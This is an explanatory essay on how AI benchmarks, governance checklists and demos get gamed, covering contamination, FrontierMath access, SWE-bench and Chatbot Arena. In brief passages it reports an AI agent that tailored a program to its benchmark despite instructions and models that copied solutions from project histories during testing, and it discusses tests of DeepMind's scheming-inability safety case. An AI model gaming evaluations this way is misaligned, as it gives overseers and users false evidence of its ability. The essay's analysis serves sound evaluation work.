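# How AI benchmarks, governance checklists and product demos are gamed, and when third-party evaluation resists it

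## What a score, a checklist and a demo are meant to prove

An AI evaluation is a procedure for finding out something about an AI system that nobody can simply look up, such as whether it writes correct code, refuses to help with a weapon, or can answer a bank's customers without inventing the bank's policies. People who choose, rank and regulate AI systems rely mostly on three kinds of evidence. A benchmark uses a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule to produce a score. A governance checklist is a list of requirements that someone goes through item by item and then signs off. A demo shows the system at work and gives viewers an impression of it.

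A system can do well on a benchmark, a checklist or a demo without having the quality that these are meant to prove, and a lot of money and reputation depends on doing well. That is why people want third-party evaluation, which means testing or auditing by a body that neither built the system nor sells it. Whether an outsider's result is harder to fake depends on details such as who pays the outsider and who has seen the questions beforehand.

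### Who wants what

Engineers building a model want an evaluation to give them a quick, rough idea of whether a recent change helped, but when the model ships, the company wants results that make a good story. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that companies highlight in release announcements and concludes that they work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for positioning a product. Companies will also spend money to get results that support the story. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

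The evaluator runs the test or audit, and may be a team inside the developer, a university group, a paid auditor or a government institute. Evaluators want findings that survive scrutiny, but they also need access to the system and usually an income, and the developer may well control both. The conclusions they can honestly draw are often modest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading AI companies, gives a sample conclusion in which the auditor has reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. That conclusion is useful, but it covers only tests and procedures, and a reader in a hurry will mistake it for a finding about safety.

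Buyers want to know whether the system will do their particular job. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work about how they use benchmarks. The interviewees used scores almost entirely to compare models. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score was not enough to secure one. Product teams often wrote their own tests because the public ones were too different from how their products would be used.

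The EU's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues point out, relies on benchmarks both for its accuracy and cybersecurity requirements on high-risk systems and for deciding which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo explains why regulation is the hardest use of benchmarks. A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot, but a regulator mostly has to rely on public, standardised evidence in advance or act after the damage is done. Companies will also optimise against whatever threshold the regulator sets. An engineer who misreads a benchmark wastes a training run, but when an unready system meets a regulatory threshold, the harm falls on people who had no part in the measurement.

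### From a result to a belief

A benchmark is a set of tasks, each paired with a reference answer or a program that checks answers. A harness (the software that supplies the prompts, tools and time limits) gives the tasks to the model and records its outputs. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks each output right or wrong. A metric then combines the marks into one number, which often goes onto a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems.

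A benchmark score reports the share of particular tasks that a model solved in a particular set-up. Readers may infer that the model is good at whatever the benchmark's title names, which can be quite a leap. In her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel critiques a claim of 87% on "graduate-level reasoning" that rests on 448 multiple-choice questions in three subjects. Readers of a leaderboard also infer that the higher-scoring of two models is the better one, a more modest inference that turns out to be better supported.

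A checklist relies on documents. A reviewer asks whether the company has a risk policy, whether it tested for bias and whether a named person is responsible for incidents, and someone answers, attaches a file and signs. To conclude that the system is safe, the reader must infer that the organisation does what the file describes and that doing it makes the system safer, and the signature alone is not evidence of either.

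A demo is meant to prove that a system works by showing it work once. But a system that fails 10% of the time has a 90% chance of getting through a single demo, even if the presenter does nothing to rig it. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving, told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that demos leave him extremely unimpressed, especially when someone has prepared them specially for the viewer. He thinks somewhat better of demos that the viewer can play with. But he describes getting to a real product as a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. A demo comes near the start of that process.

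### How much a pass is worth

There is a simple way to put a number on all this. Call a system sound if it has the quality in question, and let a "pass" be any good result: a score above the bar, a completed checklist, a demo that went well. The strength of a pass as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier a pass is from a sound system than from an unsound one. By Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds:

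$$\text{odds of soundness after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{sound})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsound})}$$

In an invented example, half of 200 systems are sound, so the odds start even. 95% of the sound systems pass the test, as do 19% of the unsound ones. The ratio of the pass rates is 95/19, or 5. Of the 114 systems that pass, 95 are sound, so a pass raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to 83%.

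Suppose developers then learn the test, so that 90% of the unsound systems pass as well, while the pass rate for sound systems stays the same. Now 185 systems pass, of which 95 are sound, so a pass raises the probability that a system is sound only from 50% to 51%. The ratio of the two pass rates has dropped to about 1.06. The certificate is almost worthless as evidence, although its wording and fee haven't changed. An evaluation in this state is theatre, meaning that people still carry it out although its result hardly depends on the quality they want to check. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest and works hard.

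Failing the test is still somewhat informative after the gaming. Before it, only 5 of the 86 systems that failed were sound, about 6%. Afterwards, 5 of the 15 that fail are sound, or 33%, which is still well below the starting share of 50%. A gamed test can therefore help filter out hopeless systems long after passing it has stopped being a reason for trust, which fits the habits of the practitioners whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed.

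The starting odds matter as well. A buyer who thinks only one product in five on the market is sound should be 56% confident in a product that passes the good version of the test, with its ratio of 5, which is a weak basis for a large contract.

A test can also be weak when nobody games it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies likelihood ratios to safety tests in which the tester tries to get harmful output from a model. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harm. Starting from even odds that the model misbehaves once in 100 prompts or once in 200, this result lowers the probability of the worse rate to about 7%. If the two rates are once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to about 44%, because 520 prompts are too few to test for a harm that rare. Kaur also notes that an attack method that works equally often on safe and unsafe models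 provides no evidence, however high its success rate. Kaur still defends testing, concluding that safety tests are informative about some claims and not others, and that one can often calculate which before running them.

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities exactly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities they would need to pursue hidden goals of their own. The paper recommends weighing evidence this way, but leaves point estimates out of its main text because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Instead, it sorts claims by how well the tests supported them. The tests of situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) gave moderate support to a narrow claim about the specific behaviours in the test suite. The tests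 of stealth gave only weak support to the broad claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth in real use. A likelihood ratio always describes how well a particular result supports a particular claim, and the usual way to oversell a result is to widen the claim without saying so.

### Goodhart and Campbell

The standard explanation for why the ratio would fall over time is Goodhart's law, which began as a joke about monetary policy. Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart and his colleagues at the Bank of England found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding to argue for steering by interest rates instead of direct limits on lending. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, the relation broke down within a couple of years for the broad measure of money, which the Bank had picked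 as its main gauge, but held for a narrower one. Much the same happened in other developed countries, where the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen.

Goodhart stated this as a law in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which he later included in a book of his essays as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In its best-known wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Most people now know the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's law* (2018), a text by Goodhart reposted on a central-banking blog, adds that the authorities who set a target also like to see it hit, and may ignore manipulation they notice by the people they control. A regulator, for example, has a reason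 to ignore manipulation of its checklist if it can call the checklist a success when everybody passes.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, proposed a similar law in the 1970s. The more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law adds to Goodhart's that the pressure grows with the stakes, so a benchmark that only researchers read should stay more reliable than the same benchmark once contracts depend on it. It also adds that the damage spreads from the measure to the activity being measured. Campbell's examples include police forces that officials judged by the share of crimes solved. A burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries,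 probably including some he had not committed. These deals distorted the statistic and made sentencing unjust.

His closest parallel to AI comes from schools in Texarkana, where outside contractors taught struggling pupils and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test, and an outside evaluator caught them. They defended themselves by saying, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

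### Fraud, gaming and the wrong test

The contractors' defence sounds outrageous, but it raises the question of what exactly they did wrong. A pass can be worthless in three different ways, which people who complain about benchmarks tend to confuse.

Fraud means stating a falsehood, such as an invented score, a tick beside a test that nobody ran, or a staged recording presented as live. Gaming, or legal optimisation, means raising the result without raising the quality while staying within the rules, so every published statement may be accurate. Gaming can also be unintentional. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Dan Luu had an AI agent spend a month speeding up a text-search program, with instructions not to tailor it to the benchmark. The program was 1.4 times as fast as a leading rival on that benchmark, but about ten times slower on many cases from a different set.

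In the remaining case, the test never measured the right thing, so a pass is meaningless even if the developer is honest and has never seen the questions. Specialists call this a lack of construct validity. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the classic argument that no dataset, whatever its title, can measure "general" ability at language or vision, because every dataset is finite, specific and tied to a context. The problem is common. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports on a review of 445 language model benchmarks, more than half of which either relied on a contested definition of what they measured or didn't define it.

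Fraud, gaming and testing the wrong thing need different remedies. Fraud calls for penalties and for someone with the power to check records. The obvious tool against gaming is a held-out test, one whose questions the developer has not seen. Neither remedy helps when the test measures the wrong thing. A chemistry exam is no evidence of good bedside manner, however secret and well policed it is. The line between fraud and gaming can be thin. A company might run different versions of a model on different benchmarks and publish the best scores under one name, as Meta's former chief AI scientist has said of Llama 4. Whether that is fraud or gaming depends on what the company told its readers.

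### The mistake that made machine learning

Benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on them, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt accepts all the standard complaints, including gaming, bias and poor transfer to the real world. But he argues that these complaints don't explain the success of ImageNet, a public set of labelled photographs. Researchers competed on it for nearly a decade, against the statistical advice to keep test data locked away, and the winning methods really were better.

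Koyejo's explanation is that models' rankings hold up on new data even when their scores do not. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web material, made it as unlike ImageNet as they could, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Koyejo cites a similar result from 2019, when Recht and colleagues put together a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Koyejo concludes that a benchmark is a decent guide to which model is better, but poor proof of how well a model will perform elsewhere. This helps engineers and buyers comparing two products. It helps a regulator much less, because a model can be better than last year's and still not be safe enough.

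In his essay, Hardt also does not promise that benchmarks will keep working as a compass for language models. Leaderboards now often merge many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. Right answers also become harder to determine as models overtake the people who grade them. And because developers now train on much of the internet, outsiders cannot know what a model has already seen when they test it. A weaker model can then outrank a stronger one because its training happened to prepare it better for the test.

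## How test questions and answers get into training

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It makes a test partly measure memory instead of ability. Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a test. They can rarely tell whether the contamination was deliberate, but it has the same effect on the score either way.

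### Copies, accidental and deliberate

The simplest way for test questions to get into training data is by accident. Researchers publish a benchmark, people paste its questions into forums and code repositories, and a company's web crawler collects them along with everything else. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports a text-matching check that flagged 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The check flagged two-thirds of the philosophy questions, but that means only six questions, since the sample had about nine per subject. Benchmark creators can add a canary string to their files, a unique run of characters that lets developers find the text and remove it before training. This only helps if people who copy the questions also copy the string.

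Reworded copies of test questions get past simple filters. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, includes one that asks how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week. A model trained on a reworded version has still seen the numbers and the answer, 624. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) simulates this by rewording all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, keeping every number and answer, and training open models on 660 of them. The paper treats this as a harder form of contamination than exact copies, because a model cannot simply match the wording it memorised.

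A developer can also train on the test on purpose. Outsiders can seldom prove this, but some evidence from November 2026 is hard to explain by stray copies of the test in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are trained on general text but not yet tuned into assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with the right answers. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, it recited 96% of the problems with their reference solutions and reproduced a typo ("examble") from the original. DeepSeek's base model recited 9%.

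A model that recites questions in the order of the test file has probably trained on that file. The recitation doesn't show whether someone added the file to raise the score or a filter failed to remove it. But DeepSeek presumably trained on much the same public web, so Baidu could probably have avoided most of this contamination.

Models sometimes recall the marking scheme as well. Terminal-Bench sets tasks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) and hides the tests that grade the results. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to state hidden grading rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, whereas its predecessor did so on 1. On a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, the testers asked the model to list its instructions. It gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, although the task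 never mentioned them. Music textbooks give similar ranges, so the model could have guessed. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the result of an earlier experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker, which the paper set out to replicate. They edited a task file so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and the model kept following the old rule.

### Practising for the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on thousands of generated problems in the same style as the test, or by tuning it to the expected answer format, without using the test questions themselves. Researchers call this "training on the test task". Branford and Kraft report a widespread assumption that developers do this for SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks.

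People disagree about whether this counts as cheating. A student who works through past papers does learn some mathematics, and a model that practises fixing bugs may get better at fixing bugs. The important question is whether the improvement carries over to tasks slightly different from the practice material.

MaxxBench tests this for coding agents. Its creators took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, changed the requirements or the starting code (for instance, by requiring lowercase filenames), and updated the grading to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested models on both versions and found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have come from the changes making the tasks harder. Still, a buyer's codebase will differ from DeepSWE by much more than a filename rule,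 so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how the models will perform on it.

### When a developer owns the test

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, very difficult maths problems, most of them unpublished. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, announced it in November 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong said that the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems still did not know this after the o3 announcement.

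Epoch later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions. The exception was a set of 50 problems, which Epoch was still finalising, for which OpenAI would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received that permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open with the contributors. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argue that such a deal defeats the purpose of an evaluation.

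By the time Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the easier tiers (1 to 3) and the solutions to 237 of them. In the hardest tier (4), it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and had not seen the other 20. This split makes it possible to check whether OpenAI's models do better on problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* made the same comparison for an earlier model.

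| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting for GPT-5.2 Pro and no statistically significant difference for GPT-5.4 Pro. This is mildly reassuring, but with so few problems only a large effect would be detectable, and the withheld problems may happen to be easier. The comparison also provides no evidence about o3's headline score, because OpenAI ran that evaluation itself.

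Privileged access to FrontierMath has not given OpenAI a lasting lead. Epoch released a revised version in June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. It can learn from the questions alone which kinds of mathematics to practise, and it can use a private copy to check its progress as often as it likes.

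### How outsiders look for contamination

The most direct way to detect leaked test questions is to search the training data for them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a typical version, which cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counts how many appear in the data. A question is "clean" if fewer than 20% of its pieces appear and "dirty" if at least 80% do. The search needs access to the data, which rules out most commercial models, and it misses reworded copies. It can also raise false alarms, since a reading-comprehension passage taken from an encyclopedia will look dirty even if the questions about it never leaked.

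Prompting a model to recite test questions and answers can reveal leaks without access to its training data, but counting only exact matches misses many of them. The ERNIE model that recited 96% of HumanEval recited only 6% of HumanEval+, an extended edition of the same problems, because a match required that edition's own reference solution. Recitation is also a poor measure of how much memorization raised a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first to last of the four models. This underestimates the model's ability, since it could probably have solved many of the leaked problems without having seen them.

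If test problems are dated, testers can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training ended. A sudden drop on the newer problems suggests that the model had seen the older ones. LiveCodeBench allows this comparison because its programming problems are time-stamped. But testers need to know when training ended, and developers don't always publish that. The comparison can also mislead if the newer problems are harder, or so similar to the older ones that practice on those is enough.

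Testers can also write new questions that match the old ones. In the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. People trying to spot one new problem among four old ones succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and people working under time pressure solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

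The largest drop in score from GSM8K to GSM1k was 8%. Models in the Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further. The leading models of the time barely dropped. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strong models had learned to reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. If so, a model whose score didn't drop may still be contaminated, but contamination did little to inflate its score, which is what most leaderboard readers need to know.

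Comparable tests from 2026 are less reassuring, though none is as clean. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* found that six models lost 7 points on average when MMLU questions referred to things indirectly, and nearly 20 points in law and ethics. The models were old, however, and indirect questions may just be harder. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed missing answer options correctly much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, as one would expect if they had seen the existing ones. The MaxxBench drops of 13 and 16 points are larger than any in GSM1k and come from strong recent models, so Zhang's finding that the best models hardly drop may no longer hold, at least for coding.

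The most careful of these studies found the least evidence of memorization. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) paired SWE-bench Verified bug reports with similar reports from the same software projects that had never been in the benchmark, then had models name the files that needed changing. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark reports and 61% of the others. With 100 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 points, so the gap could reflect memorization or chance.

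The same study includes an audit of nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. For each set-up, the auditors checked whether answers could leak through the training data, searches during the test, or the harness. They could not rule out a leak in any of these 27 cases, but they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the harness. Yang and colleagues stress that a possible leak shows that a score could be inflated, not that it is. Many complaints about contamination miss this distinction and conclude that a score is fake because the answers are online.

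### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of a benchmark losing its value as a test. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Many of the tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. It released these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers came to routinely report scores on them when launching models.

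OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 are about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

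OpenAI also looked for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question three models in varied ways, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote out a task's description and exact fix from its ID number alone, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published striking examples but no overall rate, so the audit shows that memorisation happened but not how much it raised any model's score.

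Memorization helps a model more when tests are defective. If a test requires an unstated function name, a good programmer fails it, but a model that has read the project's later code may know the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the project had added in a later version. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the bug report didn't. Scores near the top of the leaderboard had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and further gains would increasingly come from tasks like these.

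OpenAI may have had other motives for retiring the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that contaminated tests can make rivals, especially makers of open models, look better than they are. But OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had created, and its own model was among its main examples.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as the replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. Less than five months later, in July 2026, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew OpenAI's recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 tasks were broken and 531 were sound. A model that passes 80.3% of the tasks passes 587, so at least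 56 of its passes must have come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' histories during the test.

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specially for testing, rather than naming another successor. The labs knew about the problem while still advertising their scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) notes that the launch announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reported SWE-Bench Pro results with footnotes about memorisation. He adds that companies now advertise scores on internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

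### Bribing a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine dozens of datasets, so a developer who trains on test data has to choose how many to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as bribery in an election. Each dataset counts as a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it, and training on a dataset counts as a bribe that makes that voter rank the developer's model first. A leaderboard's robustness is the smallest number of bribes needed to move a given model to the top, and it depends heavily on how the leaderboard combines the rankings.

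Take an invented leaderboard with three models and five tasks, where the developer of model C wants first place.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| C | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 20 | 66.4 |

If the leaderboard ranks by average score, the developer should train on the tasks with the most room for improvement until the gains cover the gap to the leader. With $m$ tasks, a gap of $\Delta$ in the average, and possible gains $G_{(1)} \ge G_{(2)} \ge \dots$ in order of size, the number of tasks needed is

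$$k_{\text{mean}} = \min\{k : G_{(1)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\,\Delta\}.$$

Model C trails the leader by 13.6 points on average, or 68 in total. Training on task 5 alone can add 80 points, which would raise C's average to 82.4 and move it from last place to first.

Mean win rate is the share of models that a model matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. With no ties, this gives the same ranking as counting wins over rivals. A starts with 10 wins, C with 4 and B with 1. Training C on task 5 gives it two more wins and takes one from A, so A still leads by 9 to 6. Training on a second task narrows the lead to 8 to 7, and C moves ahead by 8 to 7 only after training on a third. A huge gain on one task counts for no more than a narrow win, so the developer has to cheat on more tasks.

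Gordienko and colleagues find the same pattern on real leaderboards. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model has to train on 13 tasks to top a ranking by average score and 22 to top one by mean win rate. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects and results for 22 models, it has to train on 16 subjects under average score and 44.5 under mean win rate. Finding the smallest set of tasks to train on under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software can solve the problem exactly for leaderboards of this size.

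The calculation assumes that training on a task gives the model a perfect score on it, leaves its other scores unchanged and affects no other model. It also assumes that every task takes the same effort to train on. These assumptions can make cheating look easier than it is, because leaked data often helps only partly and can lower scores on other tasks. They can also make it look harder, because practice on one task may help with similar ones, so the developer would need to train on fewer. The medians describe a typical model, but the developers most tempted to cheat usually have models near the top already. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 1% of models could reach first place by training on five or fewer tasks when models are ranked by average score, and about 0.5% could when they are ranked by mean win rate.

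Mean win rate does suffer from the instability that Hardt complains of, since adding models can reorder the ranking. Partly for this reason, the team behind HELM, a Stanford leaderboard that had used mean win rate, chose average scores for a new ranking in 2025. The rule for combining task scores also matters less if tasks leak together. A benchmark's tasks often come in one public download, and a developer who trains on all of it can inflate a model's scores on every task.

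## Testing many versions and settings, then publishing the best

A company can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest result, which researchers call best-of-N selection. It can also run one model under many settings and publish only the best score. Neither method requires training on the test questions. Each published score is a real measurement, but readers don't see the lower results.

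### How much luck adds

Every score contains some measurement error, because a model would do slightly better or worse with other questions or other voters. Suppose a company tests $N$ versions that are all equally good, with a true score of $\theta$. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the best of the $N$ scores will on average be

$$E[\text{best of } N] = \theta + c_N\,\sigma.$$

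The factor $c_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 0.6 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. With a standard error of 10 rating points, luck alone adds about 15 points to the best score among ten versions and 20 to the best among 27. Most of the benefit comes from the first few versions.

Real versions also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the winner's measured score will on average be $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ above the family's average, but only a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. With ten versions and $\tau$ and $\sigma$ both equal to 10, the winner appears to be 22 points above average but is really 11 points above. Testing many versions is therefore a good way to find a better model, but if the company publishes the same measurement it used to pick the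 winner, luck inflates the published score. A fresh test of the winner would remove that inflation.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley. Users send a prompt to two anonymous models picked at random and vote for the answer they prefer, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). Willison says billions of dollars of investment depend on these ratings.

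The ratings come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates skill from wins and losses. On the usual chess scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of the votes. For a model facing evenly matched opponents with known ratings, the formula implies a standard error of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. Luck worth 15 or 20 points is therefore realistic on the Arena.

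In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected votes from the live site between January and March 2025, along with anonymous models' answers about who had made them, which let them count the unreleased versions that companies were testing under false names. Meta had 27 in March alone, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the Arena's leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic labs had none.

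To see what a company could gain, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from their own lab, without telling the Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were about 20 points either way, so noise alone would make identical copies differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that can withdraw the lower score still gets the higher rank, even though the copies are identical. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

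The simulation in the same paper is much weaker evidence because it doesn't measure what happened on the Arena. Its figures are also inconsistent, even in the revised text of May 2025. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the first gain requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second requires 27.

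Testing private versions also gives companies data, because they receive the prompts that users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 30%. To measure the effect of this data, they trained models with different shares of it on the same training budget. Raising the share from 0% to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks improved little, which suggests that the models had mostly learned to please Arena users.

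Several of these researchers, including the lead author, work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after one of the company's models seemed to appear in too few votes. Others can check the counts of private versions, but the choice of a 100-point figure for the summary deserves more suspicion.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which describes the same result without naming Meta, one provider tested 27 private versions before making one model public in second place. But the model that voters ranked second was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, as its announcement mentioned in small print. It gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The Maverick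 that people could download was a different model, which ranked about thirty places lower when the Arena tested it.

Meta picked one version for the leaderboard and released another under the same name. This is worse than ordinary best-of-N selection, in which the public at least gets the version that scored well. Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had fudged the results.

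Private testing can do more than exploit luck, because a company that tests 27 versions learns what voters like. Voters may like flattery or length as much as correct answers. The experimental Maverick probably did please Arena voters more than the public one, and would have done so again in a second round of voting.

### Arena's reply and its later rules

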